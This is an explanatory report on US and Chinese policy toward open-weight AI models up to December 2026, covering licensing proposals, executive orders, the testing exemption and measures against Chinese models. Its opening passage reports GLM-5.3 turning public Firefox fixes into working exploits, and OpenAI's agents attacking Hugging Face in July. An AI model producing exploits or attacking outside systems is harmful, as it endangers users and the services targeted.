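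Even a flaw that defenders find first can help an attacker. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned such fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still need to get people to visit a malicious website. Faster updates would protect users from such exploits better than keeping the model's successor closed, since GLM-5.3 is already public.

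Defenders use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, calls this overstated, arguing that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their methods within a week.

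## Government policy: restriction expected, support given

Worries like Papadatos's, that attackers adapt faster than hospitals, led many people in 2023 and 2024 to expect governments to restrict powerful models. But by December 2026 the US government was encouraging American companies to publish weights. China had come closer than the United States to licensing open-weight models, through its draft export rules.

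### Calls for licences and bans

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above some level of capability. Later that month he, Sutskever and their colleague Greg Brockman wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most advanced AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They wanted to exempt open-source projects from licensing if their models stayed below a high threshold.

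Anderljung and colleagues gave fuller reasons that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wrote that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that its developer may be unable to prevent misuse, and that the abilities can spread quickly, especially if somebody publishes the weights. They argued for safety standards, reporting rules and enforcement of both, possibly through licences. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing body, so the idea had some support in both parties.

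The consultancy Gladstone AI went further in a report for the State Department that became public in March 2024. According to TIME, Gladstone urged authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences.

Most of these people were giving advice, which can be good even if no government follows it. Aschenbrenner, however, predicted in June 2024 that the US government would have some kind of AI project of its own by 2027 or 2028, with the leading laboratories locked down.

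Others doubted that licences would work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in June 2023 that training a model of a given ability was quickly getting cheaper, so a licensing agency would have to police more and more developers.

Zuckerberg made the clearest forecast of government support in the letter he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He expected governments to conclude that supporting open source was in their interest because it would make the world more prosperous and safer. He also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them, and would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies.

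### The 2023 executive order and the NTIA's answer

President Biden raised the question officially in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that reappears in China's 2026 draft. The order did not restrict publication. It described substantial benefits to innovation from publishing weights, as well as substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy.

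The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, reported on 30 July 2024. It chose to monitor open models and prepare to act if needed, rather than restrict the availability of their weights or promote openness. It based this on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently.

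It recommended that the government collect evidence about open models, compare it with agreed warning signs, and respond if the risks became serious enough, possibly by restricting access to a model's weights. The agency left the exact thresholds for later, so nobody can say whether any model released since then would have crossed them.

The recommendation came a week after Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, when open models were unusually close to the frontier. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

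Other governments regulated open models without banning them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but not those that pose a "systemic risk". California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Critics feared it would discourage companies from publishing weights, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

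### America's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. One section calls for encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, for several reasons. Start-ups can build on an open model without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and government offices often have sensitive data that they can't send to an outside company, and academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments.

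The administration also had a foreign-policy reason to support open models. They could become global standards in some areas of business and research, which gave them "geostrategic value", and the administration wanted the leading ones to be American.

The plan's practical measures were modest. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models and proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It assigned the NTIA to help small businesses adopt open models, and CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. That year's State of AI Report predicted that a major laboratory would return to open releases, partly to win the administration's favour.

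The arguments about start-ups, private data and research would have been just as good in 2023. Since then, DeepSeek had changed the competition by showing that the best downloadable model might be Chinese. The timing doesn't prove that this persuaded the White House, which was also generally opposed to regulation.

### The June 2026 order and the July letter

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 made the administration more interested in testing. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary programme for reviewing the most advanced models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government could access a model up to 30 days before release.

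Kimi K3 then renewed the argument over Chinese open models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report, says officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings as alternatives to a ban. The Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts American dealings with foreign organisations. Z.ai's case casts doubt on the article's suggestion that this would effectively cut off American access. The company was already on the list, under its old name Zhipu, when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to defend itself that July.

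On 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter against early restrictions. Xinhua counted 32 signatories in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Other counts range from 25 to 235, probably because companies kept joining.

The signatories argued that American leadership depended on a broad open ecosystem rather than on one frontier model. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace, but said that attackers were already using advanced AI and defenders needed models of similar ability. They also warned that with only a few closed models, one failure could affect everyone who depended on them. They asked policymakers to deal with unlawful distillation through specific laws, without restricting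 distillation in general, which is an ordinary method of building models.

Anthropic declined to sign the letter. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that Amodei disagreed with parts of it and was especially concerned about biological weapons. He argued that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use publicly available materials to spread an infectious disease.

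The two sides were partly arguing about different dangers. A defender can use an open model to find a software flaw and repair it within days. In biology, a model that helps an attacker make a pathogen may also help a scientist design a vaccine, but testing and distributing the vaccine would take much longer. The letter's argument about defenders is therefore fairly good for cyber attacks and much weaker for a biological attack, which was Amodei's example. Amodei would still need evidence of marginal risk to show that open weights make such an attack more likely, and the NTIA had found that evidence insufficient in 2024.

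The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Amodei wanted mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models. He was not calling for a ban. Both sides also had a financial interest in the outcome.

### The exemption for open-weight models

White House officials described the testing framework to AI companies at a private meeting on 4 August but did not publish it, so the evidence about how it treats open models comes mainly from anonymous sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said that the policy would not apply to open-weight models. A Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times reports the same about Chinese open models, and Xinhua reports it about American ones.

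The exemption may have been temporary. Xinhua reported that open-weight models that avoided review at first might have to undergo it later if they made a breakthrough in capability, but it named no models and gave no threshold. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was still unclear which models the unpublished framework covered.

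Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, supported open models on the record, telling a security conference in Las Vegas that they had a "tremendous role". He also argued against mandatory regulation, saying any such regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

Conner's title suggests that the licensing that people expected in 2023 had partly arrived. The programme was voluntary, but some industry representatives thought releasing a model without going through it would be risky. If they were right, developers of the strongest closed models faced something like a licence, while open models were exempt, even though many supporters of licensing had worried more about open models.

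The exemption is hard to defend as a safety policy, because a test before release is more valuable for an open model, which nobody can recall. But it probably did little harm in 2026, because the best open models were usually months behind closed ones that the government could already have tested. The administration also had no way to make Moonshot AI or Z.ai submit a model. CAISI could still test open models outside the programme, as it had done with Kimi K3 in July.

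Official support was less prominent elsewhere. A White House strategy for security technology, published in August, lists 15 critical areas and 12 subfields of AI. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the 24-page document never mentions open weights. The omission is only weak evidence of indifference, because the White House described the lists as incomplete and still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

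### Action against Chinese open models

In September, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of those from foreign adversaries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, took the bill as a sign of anxiety about China's progress. American supporters of open models also cited that progress as a reason for government help. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%.

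American laboratories wanted protection from competition law so that they could cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute, a think tank, proposed granting this protection only if they published capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests.

The administration also took a limited step against Chinese models. An order made public in October banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. In November, Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* described a plan to require companies to disclose on their websites whether they used Chinese models, which might discourage such use without forbidding it. Three anonymous people had told Reuters about the plan, and it was unclear whether the plan had much support.

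On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to Uren (2026), the companies chose Chinese models because these performed well enough, users could adapt them, and American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token.

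The chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone networks had bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment. In the report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they argued that a model would be even harder to remove, because people can rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

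The argument about tracing models is reasonable, but the comparison with phone networks exaggerates how hard it is to stop using a model. Companies that use a model through an API can often switch easily, whereas phone companies have to send people to replace equipment. Mint reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". A model that a company had fine-tuned and connected to many other systems would take more work to replace.

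The chairmen also wrote that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. GLM-5.3's browser exploits support that claim, but Epoch AI's broader cyber index does not. Uren thought the report was vague about the specific danger to companies using Chinese models. The report's warning that ordinary tests might miss some risks could also apply to an American model.

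The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen also wanted to remove the models from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. None of these measures would stop Chinese companies from publishing weights or ordinary Americans from downloading them.

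Uren was more impressed by a proposal for a national initiative to build American open models. The government would provide computing power and testing facilities, arrange lawful access to closed American models for training, and buy some of the results. This access would amount to legal distillation, which Uren expected OpenAI and Anthropic to oppose. The chairmen said in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) that they had examined whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. They concluded that the United States lacked a competitive open alternative.

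### The statement of 24 November

The White House's strongest endorsement came during a crisis at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been one of the most prominent supporters of the July letter. He resigned on 12 November during a scandal that raised questions about Chinese spying and chip smuggling, and the board announced his return on 23 November.

People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice-President JD Vance had pressed for his return partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models. The White House would not comment on that connection. On 24 November, an official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for open-weight models.

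This official statement came from an unnamed official speaking to one news agency, and it created no new programme or legal protection. "Long-standing" is fair if it refers to the 2025 Action Plan. "Clear" is more doubtful, because The Straits Times had reported in August that some officials in Washington had considered restricting open-weight models.

Huang defended open models again in a statement to House committees in early December. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* quotes his view that both open and closed models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". On 3 December, Republicans and Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee criticised him sharply, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Their main concern was how Nvidia's chips had reached China, so the hearing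 doesn't show that either party had turned against open weights. But Luther Lowe of the start-up investor Y Combinator had warned that political trouble for Huang could signal a coming crackdown on open weights.

### Which expectations came true

| Forecast or proposal | Made | Position in the United States by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A licensing agency for the most capable models (Altman) | 2023 | Not created; a voluntary programme tests closed models |
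| Licensing would not work (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 2023 | Not tested |
| Outlaw the publication of powerful weights (Gladstone AI) | 2024 | Not adopted |
| A government AI project by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | 2024 | Not yet due |
| Governments will decide to support open source (Zuckerberg) | 2024 | Right, for American models |

Zuckerberg's forecast was the most accurate, although he ran a company that published model weights and so had an interest in making it. He expected governments to support open models for the sake of prosperity and safety. The administration did cite economic benefits, but competition with China, his other argument in the letter, explains its policy better.

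A general dislike of regulation explains why the White House left American open models alone, but not why it banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies or considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Nvidia's lobbying probably helped, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the competition argument because Huang made that argument himself. But the House chairmen also wanted public money for American open models, while harshly criticising Nvidia over chip controls.

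People who expected restrictions had mostly treated open weights as a safety problem and thought governments would respond by controlling all powerful models in the same way. That was plausible in 2023, when Meta was the leading publisher of open weights and an American law could have stopped it from publishing them. By 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese. An American ban on publishing weights would have left those models available and removed their American competitors, so safety was a much weaker reason for one.

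Support could still weaken. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Democratic plans to investigate Nvidia and AI companies, and a business group's proposal to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically dangerous models. Such a power would be useful mainly before an open-weight model is released, so a law granting it would probably require the advance review that the White House exempted open models from in August.
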